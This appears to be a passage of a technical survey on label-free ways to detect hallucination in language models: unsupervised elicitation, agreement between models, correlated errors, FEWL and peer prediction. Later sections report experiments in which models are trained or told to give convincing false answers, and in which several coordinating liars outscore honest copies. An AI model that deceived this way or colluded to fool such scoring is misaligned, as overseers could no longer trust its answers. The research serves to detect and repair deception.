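Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels. On TruthfulQA, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy this way, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels and 63.0% for CCS. On checking solutions to school math problems, a smaller Llama model reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1% for correct labels and 67.0% for CCS. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, but it did worse on math and coding.

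Wen and colleagues report two failures. ICM can find only concepts already prominent in the model. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than chance. It also fails on long inputs because, as they explained in an earlier version of the paper, many labeled examples have to fit into the model's context at once. This is a serious limit for checking agents, whose trajectories can be very long.

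*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues), a follow-up paper, reports that ICM's contradiction check on TruthfulQA used the true labels. The check required two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when the answer key gave them the same one. For example, "Rome" and "London" are both wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host its national government, so a model that easily rejects Rome has to reject London too. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA, the most important result for factual hallucination, therefore does not show what ICM can do without an answer key.

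Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On one dataset, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46%, and a developer without ground truth would not know when to stop. A method that needs much less compute, which repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back as examples and removes contradictions, closed 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the label-free methods improved less or not at all. Coherent labels seem to bring out what a model has already learned, but they cannot supply facts it lacks.

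### Truth, belief or common opinion

On most test questions, the true answer, the answer the model has learned and the answer people usually give are the same, so a signal that scores well could be tracking any of the three. To tell which, researchers have to look at questions where these answers differ.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided wrong answers into two kinds by how much they depend on the person named in the prompt. They had models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", then blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the predictions changed. The wrong answer "Chicago" depends heavily on the name, because the model has learned a strong link between Obama and that city. For someone obscure, the model may name a plausible city that hardly depends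 on the name. Errors like "Chicago" look almost the same inside the network as correct recall, and on Llama-3-8B existing detectors found them with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that hardly depend on the name.

These errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but roughly 30% of those on the most popular subjects, which are probably the ones users ask about most. The model probably repeats many of them in every sample, in which case semantic entropy would miss them too. Training the model to abstain also worked less well on these errors. It then declined 82% of the questions on which it would have guessed, but only 33% of those on which it had learned a misleading link.

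The entity probes provide further evidence that the signal is not simply the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe on text that other models had written, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe may be detecting facts that the reading model has learned, or features that make a passage look invented. Probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it contains true facts that the smaller reading model never learned.

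Label-free methods can track something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including CCS and the relative of ICM that needs less compute, on political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. On math problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no factual answer, as they were about arithmetic.

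It is harder to tell whether any of these methods finds what a model "believes". The misleading-prompt experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that a model can hold information that its output contradicts. But the Alice experiment shows that a model also represents what other people think. Commenting on the online announcement of ICM, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one researcher said the important cases are those where "an AI knows very well what the humans want to hear" and this differs from what it believes.

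Developers can run part of this test without an answer key by inserting a random opinion into each prompt, as in the Alice experiment, and counting how often the detector's verdict matches it. A detector whose verdicts depend on the opinion is not tracking truth, but one that passes this check may still classify "Obama was born in Chicago" as true.

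## Agreement between different models

Tan and colleagues found that when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a different model seldom repeats it. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots about PGGB, and each expanded the abbreviation differently, so anyone who compared the replies had a reason to check them.

Agreement can also show how accurate each model is, without an answer key, if the models' errors are independent, meaning that one model being wrong about a claim does not change the probability that another is wrong about it. The errors of real language models are far from independent, which limits everything described below.

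### From agreement to accuracy

The idea comes from medicine, where several clinicians may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows which is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, credit them with perhaps the first treatment of the problem.

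The simplest case has three models judging the same claims, half of which are true. Each model is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, and their errors are independent. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now let b = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a model that tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes

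2 × agreement − 1 = b₁b₂

Suppose models A and B agree on 74% of the claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their b values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's b, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b is 0.8 for A. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The models' accuracies, calculated without checking any claims, are therefore 90%, 80% and 70%.

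Two models would not be enough to work out each model's accuracy from how often they agree. An agreement rate of 74% is consistent with accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also with both models being right about 85% of the time.

Even with three models, there is a mirror solution. If b is −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, the products are the same, but the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Three models that are mostly wrong can therefore agree exactly as often as three that are mostly right. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same result in terms of error rates and rule out the mirror solution by assuming that every model does better than chance. This assumption is usually safe for ordinary questions, but not for common misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without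 labeled data*, extended the approach to any number of models and met the same ambiguity.

The method of Dawid and Skene is more general. It allows more than two possible answers and gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can represent a model that accepts nearly everything. It alternates between two steps until the estimates stabilize. One step uses the current error-rate estimates to compute the probability of each possible answer to each question. The other re-estimates the error rates, using those probabilities as the answer key.

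Suppose the current accuracy estimates for models A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70%, and A calls a claim true while B and C call it false. If the claim is true, the probability of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The claim therefore has a 49% chance of being true, so A's vote almost cancels the other two. If all three models call a claim true, the same calculation gives 98.8%. The procedure can converge to a local optimum, so the result depends on the starting point.

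### When models share errors

The derivation fails badly if two of the models are copies of each other. Suppose A and B are the same model under two names, with an accuracy of 70%, and C is an independent model with an accuracy of 80%. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 62% of claims. The products are 1, 0.24 and 0.24, which gives estimates of 100% for A and B and 62% for C. The most accurate model gets the lowest estimate because it disagrees with the other two.

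This can happen even when the models aren't identical. The table also includes a case where the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means that two equally accurate models always make their errors together.

| Errors of A and B | True accuracy of A, B, C | Estimated accuracy of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
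| Identical | 70%, 70%, 80% | 100%, 100%, 62% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 70%, 70%, 80% | 82%, 82%, 69% |

With these accuracies, any correlation above about 0.1 puts the two worse models ahead of the better one.

Platanios and colleagues tried to avoid assuming that models err independently. They treated the rate at which each group of models errs together as an unknown, which leaves more unknowns than equations. Three models have seven error rates but only four agreement rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. They chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. On their two datasets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But for the identical models above, this rule would still give the wrong answer, because a solution with perfectly independent errors fits the data. Estimating accuracy without an answer key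 requires some assumption, and agreement rates alone are not enough to check whether it is true.

### How correlated real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

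More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong on a question, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a very accurate model's apparent errors.

These correlations also distort evaluations in which one model, the judge, supplies the answer key. When both models make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they could not give credit for right answers to questions they had got wrong.

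On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote cannot identify which one. Without an answer key, one would not know which model was best either, so a vote may still be sensible.

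Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

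Kohli's reference answers are the majority opinions of 100 people, so some of the "errors" are matters of interpretation. But the nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones.

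The method of Dawid and Skene does not fix this. In Kohli's main test it was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another dataset it was right on 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates correlated failure into two probabilities. If at least one model fails a question, J is the chance that both do. If both fail, E is the chance that their wrong answers match. Among questions that at least one model gets wrong, J × E is the share on which comparing the answers would not reveal the error. If J is 0.5 and E is 0.4, that share is 20%.

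On true/false claims, E is always 1, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. A question such as "What does PGGB stand for?" has a huge number of possible wrong answers, so models that all fail will often disagree. This probably explains why Tan and colleagues found few repeated errors in free answers while the multiple-choice studies found many. Developers who want to compare models should therefore let them answer freely before showing them a proposed answer, because asking a second model "Is this claim true?" turns an open question into one where E is 1.

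Models from competing companies also share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. The sample is small, and Ding notes that a few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

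All four models failed the same six of the 46 questions. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 52 models on 130 questions from the same benchmark and found no question that all of them failed. On competition mathematics problems, all the models failed together on 5.2%. Chen also notes that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a whole group fails at once, so developers have to measure that directly. When only one model in a group answers correctly, the group is useful only if something other than a vote can pick out that answer.

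### Accuracy matters more than variety

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

The agent that writes supplier profiles might produce 800 false claims a day. If two checking models each accept 20% of them, and their errors are independent, both models accept 4%, or 32 claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%, or about 70 claims. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% at the same correlation would reduce this to about 49, compared with about 58 from lowering only the correlation, to 0.2.

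Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families and found that variety helps even less than this suggests. With linear probes on the models' activations, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share did not fall at all. Kohli likewise found that judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than others, so choosing checkers from different companies is easy but gives weak protection.

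Agreement between models is better evidence for some kinds of claims than for others. Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge claims directly and corrected for their tendency to say yes. On datasets of textual entailment, yes–no questions and film reviews, between 8 and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", fewer than 3% were false.

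They also measured part of the shared error without an answer key by giving each model both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. Exactly one is true, so if two models both accept both statements, they share an error. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, both models accepted at least 6% of the same false statements. The method gives a minimum for the shared error but no useful maximum, because two models that consistently hold the same misconception will accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks the same as being right.

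### FEWL: weighting the reference models

If some models know more about a question than others, their answers should count for more. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, tried to estimate such weights without an answer key. Their method, FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs), scores an answer y to a question x by comparing it with the answers of several reference models.

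The weights are based on the idea that wrong answers are easier to recognize than right ones. For each question, a language model writes up to 25 intentionally wrong answers and a corrected version of each. For "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", one wrong answer is "Watermelon seeds are poisonous", and its correction is that eating them poses no risk of poisoning. A program then measures how close in meaning each reference model's own answer is to these statements. A reference model's expertise r is its answer's highest similarity to any corrected answer minus its highest similarity to any wrong one. The model's weight λ is eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over all the reference models.

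Suppose one reference model answers that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, and its answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the nearest correction and 0.3 to the nearest wrong answer. Another answers that the seeds make people ill, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.7. Their expertise scores, the first similarity minus the second, are 0.5 and −0.3, which give them weights of 0.69 and 0.31. This weighting works only if the model that writes the wrong answers correctly identifies them as wrong. If that model has learned a myth, it may list the truth as a wrong answer, and whichever reference model repeats the myth may then get the most weight.

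FEWL also includes what Wei and colleagues call a laziness penalty. In their example, a language model is asked for the primary colors in the RYB color model used in painting and answers red, green and blue instead of red, yellow and blue. It gives the same answer for the RGB color model used in screens, where it is correct. They argue that a language model that gives the same answer to two neighboring questions probably doesn't know the topic well.

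Their formula does something slightly different from this explanation. It compares the answer being scored, not the reference model's answer to the same question, with the reference models' answers to neighboring questions. "Red, green and blue" therefore loses points on the RYB question because it matches what the reference models answer about RGB. With N reference models hᵢ and K neighboring questions xₖ, the score is

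FEWL(y) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ g(λᵢ · sim(y, hᵢ(x))) − g((1/K) Σₖ sim(y, hᵢ(xₖ))) ]

where sim is similarity in meaning and g(v) = ½ tanh(v), a function that flattens large values. Other choices of g are possible and gave similar results.

Suppose the two reference models keep their weights of 0.69 and 0.31 on the RYB question. The higher-weighted model answers it correctly, the other answers "red, green and blue", and both answer the RGB question correctly. Let the similarity be 1 for matching answers and 0.5 for different ones. Without the penalty, the correct answer scores 0.19 and the wrong one 0.16. With the penalty, they score −0.04 and −0.22. These scores are useful only for comparing answers, since a score of −0.04 does not correspond to any probability of being right.

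The penalty can also lower the scores of correct answers. For example, "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Who wrote *Macbeth*?" are neighboring questions with the same answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples are easy to find, but they found that in TruthfulQA the correct answer to one question is rarely correct for its neighbors. Their program also excludes neighbors that are too similar.

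A further experiment casts doubt on Wei and colleagues' explanation of why the penalty works. When they replaced the neighboring questions with random ones, FEWL did as well or slightly better. The penalty may therefore work mostly by removing the credit that a vague answer gets for resembling almost any other answer, rather than by penalizing shallow knowledge of a topic. Peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers, uses a similar subtraction.

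### The theorem and its assumption

Wei and colleagues prove that, on average, FEWL gives its highest score to the best model, that is, the model that would score highest if correct answers replaced those of the reference models. The proof assumes that each reference model's expertise is the same for all questions and that all the models draw on the same set of possible answers. Most importantly, it assumes conditional independence, which means that once the best model's answer is known, a reference model's answer gives no further information about the tested model's answer.

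Under that assumption, the tested model can resemble a reference model only to the extent that both resemble the best model. The best model must then resemble the reference models at least as much as any other model does. Shared errors break the assumption. If the tested model and a reference model both wrongly learned that the primary colors in RYB are red, green and blue, they agree with each other but not with the best answer. In the extreme case, a copy of the reference model could score higher than a model that is always right. The correlations that Kim and colleagues measured suggest that the assumption is false for most pairs of real models.

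### FEWL's results

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Wei and colleagues used 940 questions from the CHALE dataset to test how often a correct, informative answer scored higher than a hallucinated one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the reference.

| Method | Correct answer scores higher |
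|---|---|
| Similarity to one GPT-4 answer | 65.9% |
| One answer, with the penalty | 69.0% |
| Five answers, equal weights, no penalty | 67.9% |
| Five answers, equal weights, with the penalty | 69.9% |
| FEWL (five answers, estimated weights, penalty) | 73.2% |

Weights calculated from the dataset's own labels gave 73.5%, so the estimated weights were almost as good. But the experiment took all five answers from GPT-4 to save time. It therefore tested a weighted form of a model's agreement with itself, and it does not show that FEWL can identify which of several different models to trust.

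On HaluEval, a larger set of 10,000 examples, FEWL scored the correct answer higher 98.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% for similarity to a single answer. Both methods did worse on TruthfulQA, which has 737 questions according to Wei and colleagues. With GPT-4 as the reference, FEWL ranked the best answer first on 202 questions and similarity to a single answer did so on 178, so both methods usually ranked another answer first.

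Wei and colleagues also report that FEWL ranked five language models in the correct order. This result is hard to interpret because they name two different sets of reference models for it, one of which contains three of the five models under test. They also describe the same column of figures as both a rate of correct answers and an error rate.

FEWL can help reduce hallucination by choosing which answers a model should learn from. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues put questions with high-scoring answers into GPT-3.5's prompt as examples. They used 121 questions on which FEWL and a simpler method, similarity to a single answer, had made different choices. Human judges preferred the replies based on FEWL's choices in 35 cases and those based on the simpler method's in 11, with 75 ties. GPT-4 judged the same replies with far fewer ties and preferred FEWL's by 68 to 23.

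In another experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, on the highest-scoring answers to TruthfulQA questions. GPT-4 then compared the fine-tuned model's replies with the original model's.

| Source of the training answers | Fine-tuned model preferred |
|---|---|
| Similarity to one GPT-4 answer | 66.7% |
| FEWL with GPT-4 | 71.6% |
| Correct answers from the benchmark | 76.4% |

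FEWL closed about half of the gap between the simpler method and the answer key. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, so the gain of five points amounts to about eight replies at most. GPT-4 judged replies on helpfulness and harmlessness as well as truthfulness, so the percentages do not measure hallucination alone. Because GPT-4 supplied both the reference answers and the verdicts, any falsehood the small model learned from it could have counted as an improvement.

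## Peer prediction: scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

Whereas FEWL rewards an answer for resembling other models' answers, peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict them. The idea comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules and payments under which people do best by acting as the designer wants. Economists developed peer prediction for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a restaurant is good.

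Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Lu, Xu and colleagues explain how it works in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. A reviewer reports "good" or "bad". The mechanism uses that report to calculate how likely another reviewer is to say "good", and pays the first reviewer according to how accurate this prediction turns out to be.

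The same scheme can apply to models that judge claims. Suppose half of the claims are true, and models A and B are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If A judges a claim to be true, B will agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Let A's score be the natural logarithm of the probability that the mechanism assigned to B's actual verdict, based on A's report. If A reports "true", its average score is 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.63. If A reports "false" instead, the mechanism assigns a probability of only 0.32 to B saying "true", and A's average score falls to 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 = −0.90. A therefore scores higher on average by reporting honestly, as long as B does too.

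Calculating 0.68 requires knowing in advance how often claims are true and how accurate the models are. This knowledge is called the prior, and the need for it was a major obstacle to using the method.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec had proposed a mechanism that does not need to know the prior. His Bayesian truth serum asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for answer k as

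ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave the answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

Peer prediction can favor a different answer from a majority vote. Lu and colleagues mention the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?", which most people get wrong because Philadelphia is the state's most famous city. Suppose 65% of respondents say yes and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The geometric means of the predictions are 82.4% for yes and 14.7% for no. "Yes" then scores ln(0.65 / 0.824) = −0.24 and "no" scores ln(0.35 / 0.147) = 0.87, so the right answer wins with a minority of the votes.

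The truth serum cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. If all respondents say yes and are certain that everyone else will too, every answer scores 0.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to the long written answers of language models. They call the models under test participants. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is in light of another's, so nobody has to supply the prior. The method has five steps:

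1. The participants answer the same question separately.
2. The method takes one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. The expert reads the question and the target's answers to three earlier questions. The program then records the log probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer.
4. The program repeats this after also showing the expert the source's answers to all four questions.
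5. The source's score is the second log probability minus the first. The method repeats the calculation for every pair and adds up each participant's scores as a source.

In symbols, the score for one pair is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

In the paper's example, three participants, Eve, Ruth and Grace, answer a multiple-choice question about when a legal rule, the best evidence rule, does not apply. Eve's answer involves a "mind-reading specialist". The expert gives Grace's answer a log probability of −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve's score is −325.4 − (−309.0) = −16.4. Eve's answer therefore made Grace's exact wording about 13 million times less likely (e¹⁶·⁴). If Grace's answer is 300 tokens long, this lowers the probability of each token by only about 5% on average.

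The totals are −16.7 for Eve, 34.9 for Ruth and 33.8 for Grace, so the method ranks the deceptive answer last. Of the two honest participants, Ruth chose "collateral matters" and Grace chose "all of the above". Grace's answer is probably right, since US evidence law makes exceptions for all the situations listed, but the method scores Ruth's slightly higher.

### What the incentive theorem proves

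Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this scoring. A participant is honest if it reports its personal answer, the one it privately arrived at. If everyone else is honest, no participant can raise its expected score by changing its answer, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The theorem's main premise is that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how the participants' personal answers are related.

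The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score for a target equals the mutual information between their answers. Altering an answer cannot add information about the target, though it can remove some, so lying cannot raise the expected score.

The table applies the score to two models that judge whether claims are true, when half of the claims are true. It assumes an ideal expert that knows how the two models' answers are related. In the second row, the expert does not know that one model is lying.

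| The two models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors, both honest | 0.07 |
| The same models, but one reverses its verdicts | −0.21 |
| The same models, but both reverse their verdicts and the expert knows it | 0.07 |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors, both honest | 0.22 |
| Identical copies, right 70% of the time, both honest | 0.69 |
| Both call every claim true | 0 |

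A model scores lower if it lies while the other is honest, and both score lower if they always give the same verdict. But if both models reverse their verdicts, they score as well as honest ones, because a reversed verdict contains the same information. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that the truth serum has this problem too. They argue that training is unlikely to lead models to reverse their verdicts, because a model normally starts close to honest reporting and would have to pass through mixtures of honest and reversed answers that score lower.

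The row for identical copies is more troubling, because two copies of a mediocre model earn three times as much as two much better models whose errors are independent. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares what the same participants earn by being honest or dishonest, not what accurate and inaccurate participants earn. A model that hallucinates usually reports the answer it arrived at, so it counts as honest.

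In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why they nevertheless expect better-informed participants to do well. The puzzle asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4, because following the curve adds a full turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say 3, but people who say 3 will not expect anyone to say 4.

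That works if participants predict each other's answers, as in the truth serum. It works less well when an expert makes the predictions, because mutual information is symmetric. Alice's answer reveals as much about Bob's as Bob's does about Alice's, so with an ideal expert and only two honest participants, both have the same expected score, even if one knows far more. With more participants, the highest score goes to the one whose answers reveal most about the rest of the group's answers, who may not be the most accurate.

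### When the priors differ

Qiu and colleagues call a shared prior unrealistic, since developers may train models on different data. They prove a weaker result for models whose priors differ by a limited amount and come at random from the same population. Honesty is then nearly an equilibrium, meaning that a participant can gain at most ε by deviating, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

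(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ)

I₀ limits how strongly any two participants' answers can be related, L₀ limits how much the priors can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

If I₀ + L₀ is 3, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the theorem requires about 2,260 participants and as many experts for a question with four possible answers. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires about 2.4 million of each. The experiments used at most 16 participants and six experts, so the theorem does not guarantee their results. A larger pool would not correct shared misconceptions either, because if most models in the population have learned a myth as fact, most of the added models probably will have too.

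### Shared errors, collusion and style

Kohli and others found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Based on an inspection of those six questions, it counts four as real shared errors and attributes each to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had learned. On such a question, each model's wrong answer helps to predict the others' answers.

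Copied training data can have the same effect. Models that all learned "Perfect Guard Group Buy" from one glossary would earn points for it, while a model that gave the film guild's name might earn nothing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides a related problem, that a participant has no incentive to report information that it knows nobody else has. They suggest a large and diverse group, so that no participant can be sure of this, but describe the remedy as a heuristic.

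The theorem also covers only one participant deviating at a time. To see what happens when several do, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and instructed some of them to give convincing false answers. The expert was Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size. A single liar scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three liars scored higher, even though they had coordinated only by following the same instruction. With a much smaller expert of 360 million parameters, the honest copies scored higher even with two liars, but results were mixed with three.

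An answer can also predict another answer's style rather than its facts. Lu and colleagues, who study reviews of restaurants and academic papers, warn that two reviews may predict each other because they share a writing style or repeat the paper's abstract. They therefore have a language model rewrite the reviews in a uniform style, and one of their two mechanisms gives no credit for anything the abstract alone would predict. In their tests on conference reviews, GPT-4's reviews scored lower on average than the human reviews they replaced, and those by the weaker GPT-3.5 scored lower still.

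The method of Qiu and colleagues removes some of the credit for style, because the expert sees the target's earlier answers in both conditions. It still gives credit for wording that two models share on the question itself. Participants typically wrote 300 to 1,000 words, including their reasoning, so the final answer makes up only a few of the tokens the expert has to predict.

### Repairing a deceptive model

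To test peer prediction as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 34.2%. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score, and its accuracy rose to 43.2%. The expert model that scored the answers had only 135 million parameters. Training on an LLM judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

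Recovering accuracy with such a small expert and no answer key is impressive. Qiu and colleagues write that training recovered "most of the drop", but the figure was only 54% here and between 50 and 62% after milder deceptive training. The training answers came from four copies of the original Llama model, only one of which was told to deceive, so most were honest, as the method requires. The same training had little effect on the undamaged model's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo some deliberate damage, but it doesn't show that the method reduces the errors an ordinary model makes.

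### Detecting deception

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. An LLM judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading source damages its predictions more than those of a strong expert, which can largely work out the answer by itself.

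This test needed labels because the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict from the scores whether a participant was honest. They knew which participants were honest because they wrote the instructions. Peer prediction can rank answers without labels, but turning the scores into a probability of honesty requires examples of known honest and deceptive answers.

A simpler test shows that size is not the only factor. Qiu and colleagues compared the scores of honest and deceptive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The honest version scored higher on 78.5% of questions with the 360-million-parameter expert and on 74.1% with an expert the same size as the participants. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive version usually scored higher, and the honest one did so on only 44.3% of questions.

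### Detecting factual errors

For factual hallucination, it matters more whether the scores distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues tested this using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters as participants. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct. Correlations with a yes–no outcome tend to be low, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute values.

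| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was better with very small models, but the 7-billion-parameter judge had the highest correlation overall. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. Since a bad choice of expert can reverse the ranking, a developer who uses peer prediction to detect factual errors still needs some ground truth.

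How well peer prediction tracks accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with accuracy across subjects and models, and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction seems to work best where answers require structured reasoning, and the general-knowledge result suggests it may work poorly on invented names, dates and events.

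### Peer Elicitation Games

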